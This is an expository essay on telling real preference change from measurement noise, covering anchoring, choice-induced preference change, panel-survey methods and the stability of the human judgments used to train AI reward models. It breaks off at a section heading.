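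On the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that Maniadis and his co-authors had misdiagnosed a failure to replicate, and that their new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. The later work as a whole suggests that arbitrary numbers sometimes affect valuations, but that nobody should expect a gap as large as $16 against $56. Even if anchoring is weak, first answers may still have a lasting influence. A student might ignore her social security number, settle on $20 because of what a friend once paid, and stick to $20 from then on.

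### Choosing and then liking

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment that later researchers repeated for half a century. Participants rate a set of items, such as posters or music albums. They then choose between two items that they rated about equally, and finally they rate everything again. On average, the chosen item rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists call the combined change the spread:

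spread = (change in rating of the chosen item) − (change in rating of the rejected item)

The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they do clashes with what they think. Someone who turns down an attractive poster can ease the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so attractive. Experimenters found the same pattern in four-year-olds, capuchin monkeys and people with amnesia.

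In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the experiment could produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. They assumed only that ratings are right on average but contain some noise, and that people tend to choose what they like better.

Imagine a woman whose liking for poster A is fixed at 6 out of 10 and whose liking for poster B is fixed at 8. On the day of the experiment she happens to rate both of them 7. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose. Since she really does like B more, she picks it, say, 80% of the time. When she rates the posters again, the errors in her first ratings don't recur, and on average she gives A a 6 and B an 8. If she chose B, the chosen poster has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, a spread of 2. If she chose A, the spread is −2. The average is

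0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2

Her preferences stayed the same throughout, even though a spread of 1.2 points looks like a change. The spread arose because her choice was further evidence about her preferences, and the experimenter used it to decide which poster to call "chosen". If she had chosen by tossing a coin, the average spread would have been zero.

Researchers had tried to rule out other explanations by comparing hard choices with easy ones, in which one item had a much higher rating. Easy choices produced less spread. Dissonance theory predicts this because giving up something you dislike causes little conflict, but Chen and Risen's argument predicts it too. If a woman has already rated one poster 9 and the other 3, the experimenter learns hardly anything new from her choice.

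Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, checked the argument by simulating the experiment 10,000 times with artificial participants whose preferences could not change. Spread appeared after hard choices and barely at all after easy ones. When both items had high ratings, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item, and when both had low ratings, most came from a rise in the chosen one. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, because rejecting something good and accepting something bad are the uncomfortable parts of a choice. In the simulation, the cause is simply noise. Very high ratings usually include some upward noise, so both items tend to fall the next time, and the worse one falls further.

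The artefact could also explain the amnesia result, which psychologists had taken as evidence that a choice can change a preference even when the person doesn't remember choosing. If the choice only reveals an existing preference, people with amnesia would show the same pattern without remembering the choice.

Chen and Risen demonstrated the problem in human participants by moving the choice to the end. Participants rated the items twice before choosing, and their ratings had already spread apart in the direction of the choice they would later make.

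In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found an error in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof and built a model that satisfies all the proof's assumptions but can produce a negative spread. This can happen when the first ratings are unequal. Suppose a woman likes poster A one point more than poster B but first rates them 8 and 6. If she chooses A and later rates both posters accurately, the gap shrinks from two points to one and the spread is −1. Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the design is flawed but that decades of positive results are still informative. They also prove that the artefact is always positive when the two first ratings are identical. Experimenters often used such pairs, and three studies with the choice at the end found a positive spread, so the bias is also a problem in practice.

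The same mistake is easy to make outside the laboratory. A pollster might interview voters before and after an election, sort them by how they voted, and find that they like their candidate more than they did before. Some of that extra liking was probably there all along, but noise in the first interview hid it.

### What is left after the correction?

Researchers have since designed experiments that avoid the artefact. Some use a control group that rates the options twice before choosing, and count only the extra spread among people who choose after the first rating and before the second. Others make sure that the choice can't reveal existing preferences. Tali Sharot and her colleagues told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too fast to read, and asked them to pick one anyway. The screen actually showed nonsense. Participants still gave higher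 ratings afterwards to the destination they thought they had picked, but not when a computer had picked for them.

Izuma and Murayama pooled the four suitable experiments they could find and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. The average was 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 studies free of the artefact, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that selective publication explained the effect.

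An effect of that size is modest. If it were the difference between two separate groups, a random person who had made a choice would show more spread than a random person from the control group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if choosing had no effect. The effect is about a third smaller than the old figure of 0.61, which suggests that roughly a third of the apparent change was noise, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments. Choosing does seem to change preferences a little, but anyone who measures the change without a control group will overestimate it.

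### Choices people never made

In choice blindness experiments, the experimenter uses a conjuring trick to hand a participant the photo of the face she rejected, and she usually explains why she picked it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether she would still prefer that face later. Because the experimenter decides which choices to swap, a later preference for the rejected face can't be explained by the original choice revealing what she already liked.

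Forty people chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped three of the faces they picked for the ones they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed odd. When they went through all the pairs again, they chose the same face 93% of the time if there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap. For swaps they had missed, the figure was 44%, so they usually chose the face they had originally rejected. The 44% calls for some caution because people may be more likely to miss a swap when they have no strong preference. Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their main comparison on all the swaps, noticed or not.

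At the end, participants rated every face separately. Without a swap, they rated the face they had chosen 1.2 points higher than the other on a 10-point scale. With a swap, they still rated their original choice higher, but by only 0.2 points.

Participants had spent extra time looking at the swapped face, and people often come to like what they see more of. In a second experiment, the researchers tested this explanation by openly handing some people the face they had rejected and letting them look at it for ten seconds. These people stuck to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had been tricked, so looking longer can't explain the whole effect. Believing that they chose the face also seems to matter. Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what they like partly by observing what they do, much as they would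 for somebody else.

The tricked group in the second experiment gave no ratings between their two rounds of choices, and swapping lowered their consistency by about 22 percentage points, compared with 37 in the first experiment. The two experiments used different people and the difference could be chance, but a smaller drop is what one would expect if rating the faces had helped establish the new preference.

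All of this happened within a single session. A participant may have repeated her supposed choice because she remembered making it a few minutes earlier, and the experiment can't show whether she would still prefer that face a month later. Evidence for longer effects comes from other designs and is weaker. Sharot and her colleagues reported that choices between holiday destinations still affected ratings three years later. Izuma and Murayama doubt this, because the control was a second set of choices that the same people made three years after the first, and these might have been more or less noisy. The original report also showed a significant difference from this control only for the immediate ratings. Another team found that choices still affected how pleasant people rated various smells a week later, but those participants had decided whether to pay for a smell before knowing what it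 was, so they may have been justifying the expense.

### Constructed preferences that fade

Many constructed preferences seem to disappear quickly. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as working in a cubicle or commuting for 35 minutes. The students then imagined choosing between two offers, one with a private office and a short commute, and the other with better pay and more holiday. Just after they chose, their ratings of the features had shifted to favour the job they had taken. A student who chose the better-paid job might now think a cubicle wasn't so bad. A week later, the desirability ratings had gone back to about where they started.

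The free-choice artefact can't explain why the shift faded. If the students' choices had only revealed fixed preferences, they should have predicted the students' ratings a week later just as well as those on the day.

In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shift was gone within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups. It remained among students who had accepted a cubicle and a long commute for higher pay. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this exception but suggest that making such sacrifices for money may require more self-conscious thought.

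The conclusion that the shifts disappear completely is a little too strong. The students in the first experiment also rated the importance of each feature on a scale from 0 to 8. For features that counted against the job they chose, importance fell from 5.7 to about 4.6 and was still only about 4.8 after a week. A small lasting change in the other ratings would be hard to detect with 28 participants.

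The jobs were also imaginary, and before the final ratings the students read that both companies had moved out of state, so they had no reason to think about the decision again. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when people keep thinking about a decision, as someone who regrets buying a car might do every time she fills the tank.

### Preferences that settle with practice

Making the same kind of decision repeatedly may make people's preferences steadier. In *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), 39 students each made 12 choices from sets of three microwave ovens, then rated each oven. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated another oven in the set higher. Violations fell from 60% in the first six choices to 49% in the last six. The students also chose faster as they went on and became more confident about how much they cared about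 price, power and capacity.

The early choices were only slightly better than chance, since a student who picked ovens at random would violate her later ratings about 67% of the time. The fall in violations also doesn't show that preferences were settling. If a student's taste drifted steadily throughout the session, her later choices would still agree better with her final ratings, because she made them closer in time to those ratings.

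Practice may also raise confidence without improving consistency. In another experiment in the same paper, 84 students learned in one of several ways about annoying noises that earned them different numbers of points. Some began with hard choices, such as between a loud noise with many points and a quieter one with fewer. Others began with easy choices, in which one option was plainly better. Students who began with easy choices were later the surest of their preferences, but they were no more consistent than the rest and possibly less so, although the groups' total violations did not differ significantly.

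What people learn from a choice may depend on which options they were offered. Amir and Levav (2008) found in *Choice construction versus preference construction* that people who chose from sets containing an inferior decoy learned to use the decoy as a cue and were less certain how much each feature mattered to them. Their later preferences were therefore unstable without the decoy.

*Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports the opposite. In one experiment, students chose among products such as laptops and toothpaste, spent about five minutes on something else, and then chose again from sets that included a middle option, which people tend to pick when they are unsure of their priorities. Students whose first sets had contained decoys picked the middle option 31% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had first chosen between two options without a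 decoy and 49% for those who had made no earlier choices. An ordinary choice between two products involves the kind of trade-off that Hoeffler and Ariely recommend, but making one had apparently taught students almost nothing about their priorities.

The evidence for settling and the evidence for fading conflict less than they seem to. Preferences settled in experiments that lasted minutes and repeated the same kind of question. Fading appeared when a decision was over and people had nothing more to do with it. A preference might well persist through a dozen decisions in one afternoon and be gone by the following week. Few experiments have combined many repetitions with a long delay, which would best resemble how people learn their own taste in coffee or films.

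### Effects on a series of answers

Suppose the film rater's ratings would average 60 if each were independent of the rest, but on a gloomy evening she starts with a 48. The table uses invented numbers to show her average later ratings under three assumptions.

| Effect of the first answer | Ten minutes later | A month later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| An effect that fades | 50 | 60 | 60 |
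| She sticks to it | 48 | 48 | 48 |

If the effect fades, a researcher's conclusion will depend on the time between sessions. A researcher who asks twice in one evening will get 48 and then about 50, and will think the rater's answers are highly reliable. Another who waits a month will get 48 and then 60, and may think the rater has come to like the film more.

If people stick to their first answers, their ratings will look like an excellent measure of stable tastes. Suppose a large group of people would all accept 40 cents to hear a sound. An arbitrary starting number leads half of them to say 30 cents and the other half 50, and each person's later answers vary randomly around that first figure by 5 cents either way. The variance between people is 100 and the variance within each person's answers is 25, so the measured reliability is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.80. Most researchers would be pleased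 with that reliability, although every lasting difference between these people came from the starting number.

Settling causes a different error. In the earlier example of a group with fixed likings, the likings had a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise had one of 12, which gave a correlation of 0.74 between sessions. If practice cuts the noise to 6 points, the correlation between later sessions rises to 400 ÷ 436, or about 0.92. An analyst who assumed constant noise would conclude that people's tastes had been changing at first and then became more stable, when only the precision of their answers had improved.

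Noise can also turn into drift when one answer has a lasting effect on later ones. The film rater's 48 began as an accident of mood, but if she remembers it and rates the film 48 from then on, the lasting change in her answers counts as drift. Choice blindness suggests how this could happen even when no experimenter secretly switches the choice. A woman who slightly prefers one face might carelessly pick the other, conclude that she must like it, and pick it again next time. If a rater's previous answers only partly guide her, her ratings will wander as new accidents add to old ones, and they may look just like those of someone whose taste is changing by itself.

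An experiment can reveal some of this where passive observation can't. In one session, a researcher could give a random half of the participants a high starting number and the other half a low one. If the two groups' answers still differ at the next session, when nobody gets a starting number, the earlier session has affected later answers, and the size of the difference shows how much of that effect remains.

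## Can drift be told apart from noise?

Two rounds of answers can't show whether people's preferences changed, because the correlation between the rounds gives only the product of reliability and stability. Interviewing more people would measure that product more precisely but wouldn't separate reliability from stability.

A third round helps because noise lowers the correlation between any two rounds equally, however far apart they are, while drift accumulates. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise turned this difference into a method. R Documentation's *heise*, the manual page for a program that applies it, lists the results as one reliability and three stabilities. The method rests on three equations, in which r is a correlation between answers, s is a stability, and the digits show which rounds they connect:

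r12 = reliability × s12

r23 = reliability × s23

r13 = reliability × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

reliability = r12 × r23 ÷ r13

The stabilities are s12 = r13 ÷ r23 and s23 = r13 ÷ r12. If neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.6, the estimates depend only on the correlation between the first and third rounds.

| First-to-third correlation | Reliability | Stability per interval |
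|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Converse's surveys resembled the top row, which is why he concluded that hardly anyone was changing their mind.

The method works only if answers are equally reliable in every round and the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the others. Preferences must also change as a Markov process, in which the next state of a preference depends only on its present state. This last assumption is doubtful if part of a person's taste is permanent and part is passing.

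Suppose answers have a true reliability of 0.6, half of the real differences between people are permanent, and only 20% of the other half carries over from one round to the next. Stability is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 over one interval and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52 over two, so the correlations between answers are 0.36 and 0.312. Heise's formulas then give a reliability of 0.42 and a stability of 0.87. They count most of the short-lived change as noise, which makes the preferences look much steadier than they are.

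*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that even minor departures from the Markov assumption can badly bias the estimated reliability, and that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. In the table's second row, an error of 0.05 in the first-to-third correlation, which is ordinary with 200 people, would move the reliability from 0.80 to 0.72 or 0.90.

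Three rounds also can't show that the assumptions have failed, because three unknowns can fit almost any three correlations. A fourth round makes it possible to check the assumptions. In the example with permanent and passing tastes, Heise's figures predict a correlation of 0.27 between the first and fourth rounds, but the actual correlation would be 0.30.

### One person's ratings

Correlations of this kind describe groups, but with a long enough record, an analyst can also try to separate drift from noise in a single person.

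Suppose the film rater rates the same film every month. Her liking follows a random walk, which means that each month it moves up or down by a random amount from wherever it was, with no tendency to return. Each rating is her liking that month plus some noise. The difference between two ratings k months apart therefore contains k movements of her liking, plus the noise in the later rating, minus the noise in the earlier one. Variances of independent amounts add up, even when one amount is subtracted, so

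mean squared change over k months = k × drift variance + 2 × noise variance

If the drift variance is 9 and the noise variance is 100, her liking typically moves 3 points a month, and her ratings typically differ from it by 10.

| Months between ratings | Mean squared change | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 96% |
| 4 | 236 | 85% |
| 12 | 308 | 65% |
| 24 | 416 | 48% |
| 48 | 632 | 32% |

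Almost all of the change in measured preferences from one month to the next is noise, but after two years drift accounts for about half of the change. If the analyst plots the mean squared change against the time gap between measurements, the points lie on a straight line. Its slope is the drift variance, and its height at a gap of zero is twice the noise variance.

That works with unlimited ratings. With 100 ratings, which take more than eight years to collect, even the most efficient method would estimate the drift variance of 9 with a standard error of roughly 5. The three ratings of 62, 48 and 71 are far too few to tell drift from noise.

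### Did Americans change their minds?

Sociologists have applied the same reasoning to surveys of thousands of people, each interviewed a few times. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compared two models of how adults answer. In the active updating model, a person starts from her last answer and adjusts it for whatever has happened since, so the changes last. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed tendency, and events move her answers away from it only temporarily.

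The models make different predictions about a third answer. Under active updating, the best guess is the second answer, and the first adds nothing. Under settled dispositions, the two earlier answers are equally informative, and the best guess is their average. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

expected third answer = α + φ × β × second answer + (1 − φ) × β × first answer

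Here β measures consistency, meaning how well the earlier answers together predict the third. It is 0 if people answer at random and close to 1 if their answers hardly fluctuate. The parameter φ is the second answer's share of the predictive weight. It is 0.5 if everyone's disposition is settled and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more important. The constant α accounts for any shift in the average. If α is 0 and β is 1, a person who answered 62 and then 48 should next answer 55 when φ is 0.5, and 48 when φ is 1.

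They applied this to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of Americans three times each, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. For 75 of the questions, allowing φ to differ from 0.5 didn't improve the model enough to justify the extra parameter. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched sides between the first two interviews. If all those switches had been temporary, about half of the switchers, or 129, should have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The 18 extra people are less than 1% of the sample, even though φ for this question was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the other questions.

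Lasting change was more common on some subjects. It appeared on all six questions about gay rights, in years when prominent politicians were changing their positions. It also appeared in party loyalty and gun ownership. The amount of updating differed by age on 22 questions, and people under 30 updated more on most of them.

A question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ, which was 0.95 in the group interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. But the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama between the first two interviews, so people were judging a different administration. A woman who trusted Obama and distrusted Bush could permanently change her answer without changing her opinion of either man.

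### What a low φ leaves open

Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that errors in the answers pull φ towards 0.5. The pull can be strong. The table shows the φ their equation would give for three imaginary populations in which everybody's preference drifts, as in Heise's model, and nobody has a settled disposition.

| Reliability | Stability per interval | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
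| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

In the first two rows the preferences change at the same rate, and φ differs only because the second population gives noisier answers. The φ of 0.59 in the last row is within the range that Kiley and Vaisey found for most questions. Yet with a stability of 0.90 every two years, preferences would correlate at only 0.59 with their values ten years earlier. Kiley and Vaisey's evidence therefore rules out large, lasting changes over a few years on most questions, but not slow drift by nearly everyone. The figure of less than 1% is the surplus of lasting switches over temporary ones. The number of people whose opinions moved may be much larger.

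A second method gave similar results. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, fitted models to all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each question separately in each group of respondents, which gave 536 cases. A settled dispositions model fitted best in 71% of the cases and an active updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions showed updating in every group: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars and had a gun at home. The gun result is a reassuring check on the method, since a gun that someone buys usually stays in the house. Vaisey and Kiley also point out that a person with a settled disposition may still give a different answer every time.

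In *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021) asked roughly 400 people in Germany the same 47 questions three times and found lasting change on only four. But the interviews were two or three months apart, which left little time for anyone to change.

### Longer surveys

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, analysed 428 measures from six long-running surveys in five countries and found strong support for lasting change in adulthood. In his model, each person has their own starting point and straight-line trend, and their yearly answers fluctuate around that line.

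Lersch disagrees with Kiley and Vaisey more about how to describe change than about how much there is. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report that the model with personal trends did best on 297 of Lersch's 428 measures and a model without lasting change on 112. But people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average, which is 1.4 points on a scale where people's likings have a standard deviation of 20 points. A large, long survey can detect a movement that small where a short one can't, so the number of questions on which change is found depends as much on the surveys as on the people.

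Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, therefore measured how much change there was. They used Lersch's model to divide the variation in answers into lasting differences between people, each person's trend, and a remainder made up of noise and short-lived change. Their measure, called ω, is

ω = variation from trends ÷ (variation from trends + variation from lasting differences)

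Across 609 questions from seven surveys, the median ω was 0.094 and the highest was 0.26. Lasting differences usually accounted for 55–70% of the variation in answers, trends for 3–8%, and the remainder for 22–37%. When Edelmann and colleagues left out each person's last interview, ω usually fell for a given question, as expected if change builds up over time.

Some of the remainder may be drift that doesn't follow a straight line. A man who warms to a political party for ten years and then cools towards it for ten has a flat trend, so the model treats his changes as fluctuation. If preferences follow a random walk, the best-fitting straight line captures on average only 60% of each person's movement around her own mean. The true share of change may therefore be somewhat larger than ω suggests, but it would still be small compared with the differences between people.

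### Two raters with the same record

All these methods assume that a person has a preference, fixed or changing, and that noise affects her answers but not the preference itself. A constructed preference can break this assumption without making the record of her answers look any different.

Suppose Ann and Bea each rate the same film every month. Ann's liking follows the random walk described above, with a drift variance of 9 and a noise variance of 100. Bea has no independent liking for the film, only an anchor, which is a rough sense of the number she usually gives. Each month she answers with the anchor plus a fresh random amount that depends on what comes to mind and has a variance of 134.8. Her anchor then moves 26% of the way towards her answer. If the anchor is at 60 and she says 48, it falls to about 57.

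Ann's change from one month to the next is the movement in her liking, plus this month's noise, minus last month's. Its variance is 9 + 100 + 100 = 209. Two neighbouring changes share one month's noise, which raises the first and lowers the second, so their covariance is −100. Changes further apart share no terms, so their covariance is 0.

For Bea, write u(t) for the fresh amount in month t, and use the more exact figure of 25.8% for the movement of her anchor:

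answer(t) = anchor(t) + u(t)

anchor(t) = anchor(t−1) + 0.258 × u(t−1)

Last month's answer was anchor(t−1) + u(t−1). Subtracting it from this month's answer gives

change(t) = u(t) − 0.742 × u(t−1)

This change has the same figures as Ann's. Its variance is 134.8 + 0.742² × 134.8 = 209. Neighbouring changes share one u, so their covariance is −0.742 × 134.8 = −100, and changes further apart have a covariance of 0.

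The values 0.742 and 134.8 come from matching Ann's record, which requires a multiplier θ and a variance V that satisfy θ × V = 100 and (1 + θ²) × V = 209. Dividing the second equation by the first gives θ + 1/θ = 2.09. The solution below 1 is θ = 0.742, which makes V = 134.8.

Ann's changes therefore also have the form u(t) − 0.742 × u(t−1). In her case, u(t) is the error in the best possible forecast of her next rating from her past ones. That forecast moves 26% of the way towards each new rating, just as Bea's anchor does. Bea is in effect forecasting her own answers, much as self-perception theory would suggest.

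If the random amounts follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, variances and covariances determine the probability of every possible series. Ann and Bea are then equally likely to produce any given sequence of monthly changes, so even a very long sequence wouldn't show which woman produced it. Their first ratings also have the same distribution if Bea's anchor starts at 60 and Ann's liking starts at a random point around 60, with a variance of 34.8.

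Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value. The size of the lasting movement in these ratings is identifiable. Bea's anchor moves with a variance of 0.258² × 134.8 = 9 a month, the same as Ann's liking, so an analyst who finds a drift variance of 9 is right about both. The cause of the movement isn't identifiable. Ann's liking would have moved even if nobody had asked her about the film, whereas Bea's anchor moves only because she answers. The amount of noise isn't identifiable either. Ann's ratings contain noise with a variance of 100 that has no effect on later ratings, while 26% of every fresh amount in Bea's ratings carries over into her later ratings.

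The two can also be mixed. A third woman's anchor might move 10% of the way towards each answer and also drift by itself with a variance of 7.9. If her fresh amounts had a variance of 111.1, her record would be the same as the other two women's.

The match is less close if the random amounts aren't normally distributed. Suppose Ann's liking stayed the same for years and then fell by 40 points after she read an essay about the director. Her ratings would stay about 40 points lower. If one of Bea's ratings fell by 40 points, her anchor would fall by only about a quarter of that, or 10 points. Rare, large changes are therefore easier to interpret than slow, steady ones.

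Kiley and Vaisey consider the possibility that a survey changes people's opinions. They count such changes as active updating and regard what caused them as irrelevant, which makes sense when the question is whether adults change at all. But a researcher who wants to know how preferences would have developed without the survey needs to know what caused the changes.

### Asking some people more often

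An experimenter could tell Ann from Bea by changing how often they rate the film, because Ann's liking drifts with time while Bea's anchor moves with the number of questions. Suppose the first and last ratings are a year apart, and the experimenter randomly chooses how many ratings each person gives in between. The table shows the mean squared change over the year if everyone is like Ann and if everyone is like Bea.

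| When people rate the film | Everyone like Ann | Everyone like Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end only | 308 | 209 |
| Every month | 308 | 308 |
| Every week | 308 | 668 |

The experimenter would need about 210 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 209 and 308. Comparing weekly ratings with ratings only at the start and end would take about 25 people per group. But weekly questions could have other effects. People might get bored, or remember their last number and repeat it.

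Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*, used this kind of randomization on a large scale. In 2020 they invited 5,598 members of a German survey panel to answer weekly questionnaires about the pandemic for 16 weeks, on top of their usual survey every two months. Another 799 members, chosen at random, received only the usual surveys. In 112 comparisons of the two groups' later answers, the researchers found 21 differences, but only five remained after they adjusted for the number of comparisons and for differences in who took part. Four of the five concerned COVID-19. For example, people who had answered the weekly questions rated the disease's threat to them personally 0.81 points lower on an 11-point scale.

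These results should reassure anyone who uses survey averages, but they hardly bear on Ann and Bea. Bea's anchor is as likely to rise as to fall, so a thousand people like her could answer every week without moving the group's average. Cornesse and colleagues compared average responses, but detecting such changes would require measuring how far each person had moved from their own earlier answers. The panel asks about two-thirds of its regular questions at least once a year, so its records might allow this comparison for questions that also appeared in the weekly surveys.

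Silber and colleagues planned an experiment that would come closer. It would extend their German study to six rounds with a randomized design and look for effects of repeated questioning. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) did run a randomized experiment with six rounds at different intervals, but they studied whether people answered more carelessly as the rounds went on.

Studies without randomization offer a few hints. If people stuck closely to their earlier answers, their answers should become more consistent as a survey continues. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, found no clear sign of this among Australians who answered the same 33 questions in four rounds. Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, in *Panel conditioning in difficult attitudinal questions*, compared experienced respondents with new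 ones on hard questions about preferences. The new ones said "don't know" more often, but the preferences the two groups expressed did not differ systematically. Neither result rules out respondents like Bea, whose answers don't become steadier with practice or lean in any direction.

How likely people are to anchor on their earlier answers depends on the question. Someone who faces hundreds of survey questions every two years is unlikely to have an anchor for each one. Someone who rates films on a website can often see her old ratings, and someone who names a price for the same coffee every week will probably remember roughly what she said. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) tested whether people remembered their survey answers after four months, to distinguish those who repeat an answer because they remember it from those who simply haven't changed. A memory test could miss some anchors, though,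 since a forgotten answer might still influence the next one.

### Change that is too fast to see

Drift can also look like noise when it is fast compared with the time between measurements. Suppose a woman's liking for a song varies around a fixed level, and half of any departure from that level remains a week later. Her liking on one day correlates at 0.91 with her liking on the next, so someone who asks her daily will see it move gradually up and down. After four weeks the correlation is 0.06, and after a year it is practically zero. A researcher who asks once a year will see only scatter, even if the woman always reports exactly how much she likes the song that day.

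Kiley and Vaisey describe the same limit to their test. If people change their minds between every pair of interviews, active updating looks the same as settled dispositions reported with a lot of error. When interviews are two years apart, researchers can't tell someone who held a firm opinion for six months from someone who misread the question.

Detecting drift in a single person by asking more often takes a large number of answers. The woman in the example of Zaller and Feldman's model goes with the majority of three considerations. If the share of her considerations favouring higher government spending rises from 60% to 70%, her chance of choosing higher spending rises from 64.8% to 78.4%. With ten answers before the change and ten after, she would choose it on average six or seven times in the first period and about eight in the second, a difference that could easily be luck.

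The usual formula for the number of answers needed in each period is

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two chances. The 7.85 provides an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For this woman,

n = 7.85 × (0.228 + 0.169) ÷ 0.136² ≈ 170

She would have to answer about 170 times before the change and 170 times after it. The answers would have to be independent, so she couldn't remember one while giving the next. At one answer a week, each period would last more than three years, and her considerations would have to stay the same throughout. At ten answers a day, each period would last 17 days, but she would soon be repeating answers she remembered.

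Researchers usually get round this by combining many people's answers, which can reveal a change in the group without showing who changed. Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data*, simulated over two million surveys under different assumptions about how many people changed their minds and by how much, then looked for the assumptions that best reproduced real answers. In the best match for a question about legalizing marijuana, 25% of people became more favourable by 0.9 standard deviations. That is far more change than the φ test suggested for the same question, perhaps partly because α in that test absorbs movement that people share. For a question about abortion on request, the simulations fitted the answers almost equally well whether 10% of people changed or everyone did.

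Vaisey and Keskintürk then tried to identify the individuals who had changed in their simulated surveys, where they knew the right answers. Even with the best-fitting assumptions, their method found only 21% of the people who had changed on abortion, and it correctly classified 83% of the others as unchanged. At these rates, if 200 people in a group of 1,000 had changed, the method would flag about 40 of them and about 140 people who hadn't. They did better on average with a study that asked 213 people about immigration spending 17 times, but they couldn't reliably identify the people who had changed in any of their three examples.

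## How stable are the human judgments that AI systems learn from?

Many AI systems learn from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a chatbot's answers or say which of two they prefer. A program called the reward model learns to predict these judgments, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People usually judge each item only once, so the data can't show whether they would judge it the same way next week. To find out, researchers have to ask again or search existing datasets for items that the same person happened to judge twice.

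### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants read eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They made 60 choices in each session, which took about 22 minutes, and could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart. The results come from the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

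Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' sides to make the repeats hard to recognize. In the two easiest pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient.

Participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Two answers from the same person conflict more often than that. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, any two of her answers will conflict 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Even someone who flipped a coin every time would usually favour one patient by luck, so over six answers her departures would average only about 34%. The 20% rate for the least steady pair is therefore more than half the rate expected from guessing.

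Answers varied more when the choice was close, and when a participant took more of the facts into account. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, because it depends on how people think about the choice. But random noise would also change answers most often when the choice is close. An error of a few points can reverse a participant's answer if she values one patient at 60 and the other at 58, but not if she values them at 80 and 40.

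The timing of the sessions gives better evidence of change. For each participant and session, the researchers fitted a statistical model that weighted each fact about the patients. They then checked how often the models from two sessions would pick the same patient in 10,000 new pairs, after allowing for agreement by chance. As in the long-running surveys, only drift should make agreement fall further as the gap between sessions grows. Agreement fell with time, but the rank correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in ranks. People who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, so their morals had little time to change.

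The researchers also trained a program on each person's choices from one session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable participants, its error rate rose slightly over time in three of four comparisons. When the program was trained on the first session, a fourfold increase in the number of choices since training raised its error rate by less than two percentage points.

### How much would a perfectly consistent person seem to change?

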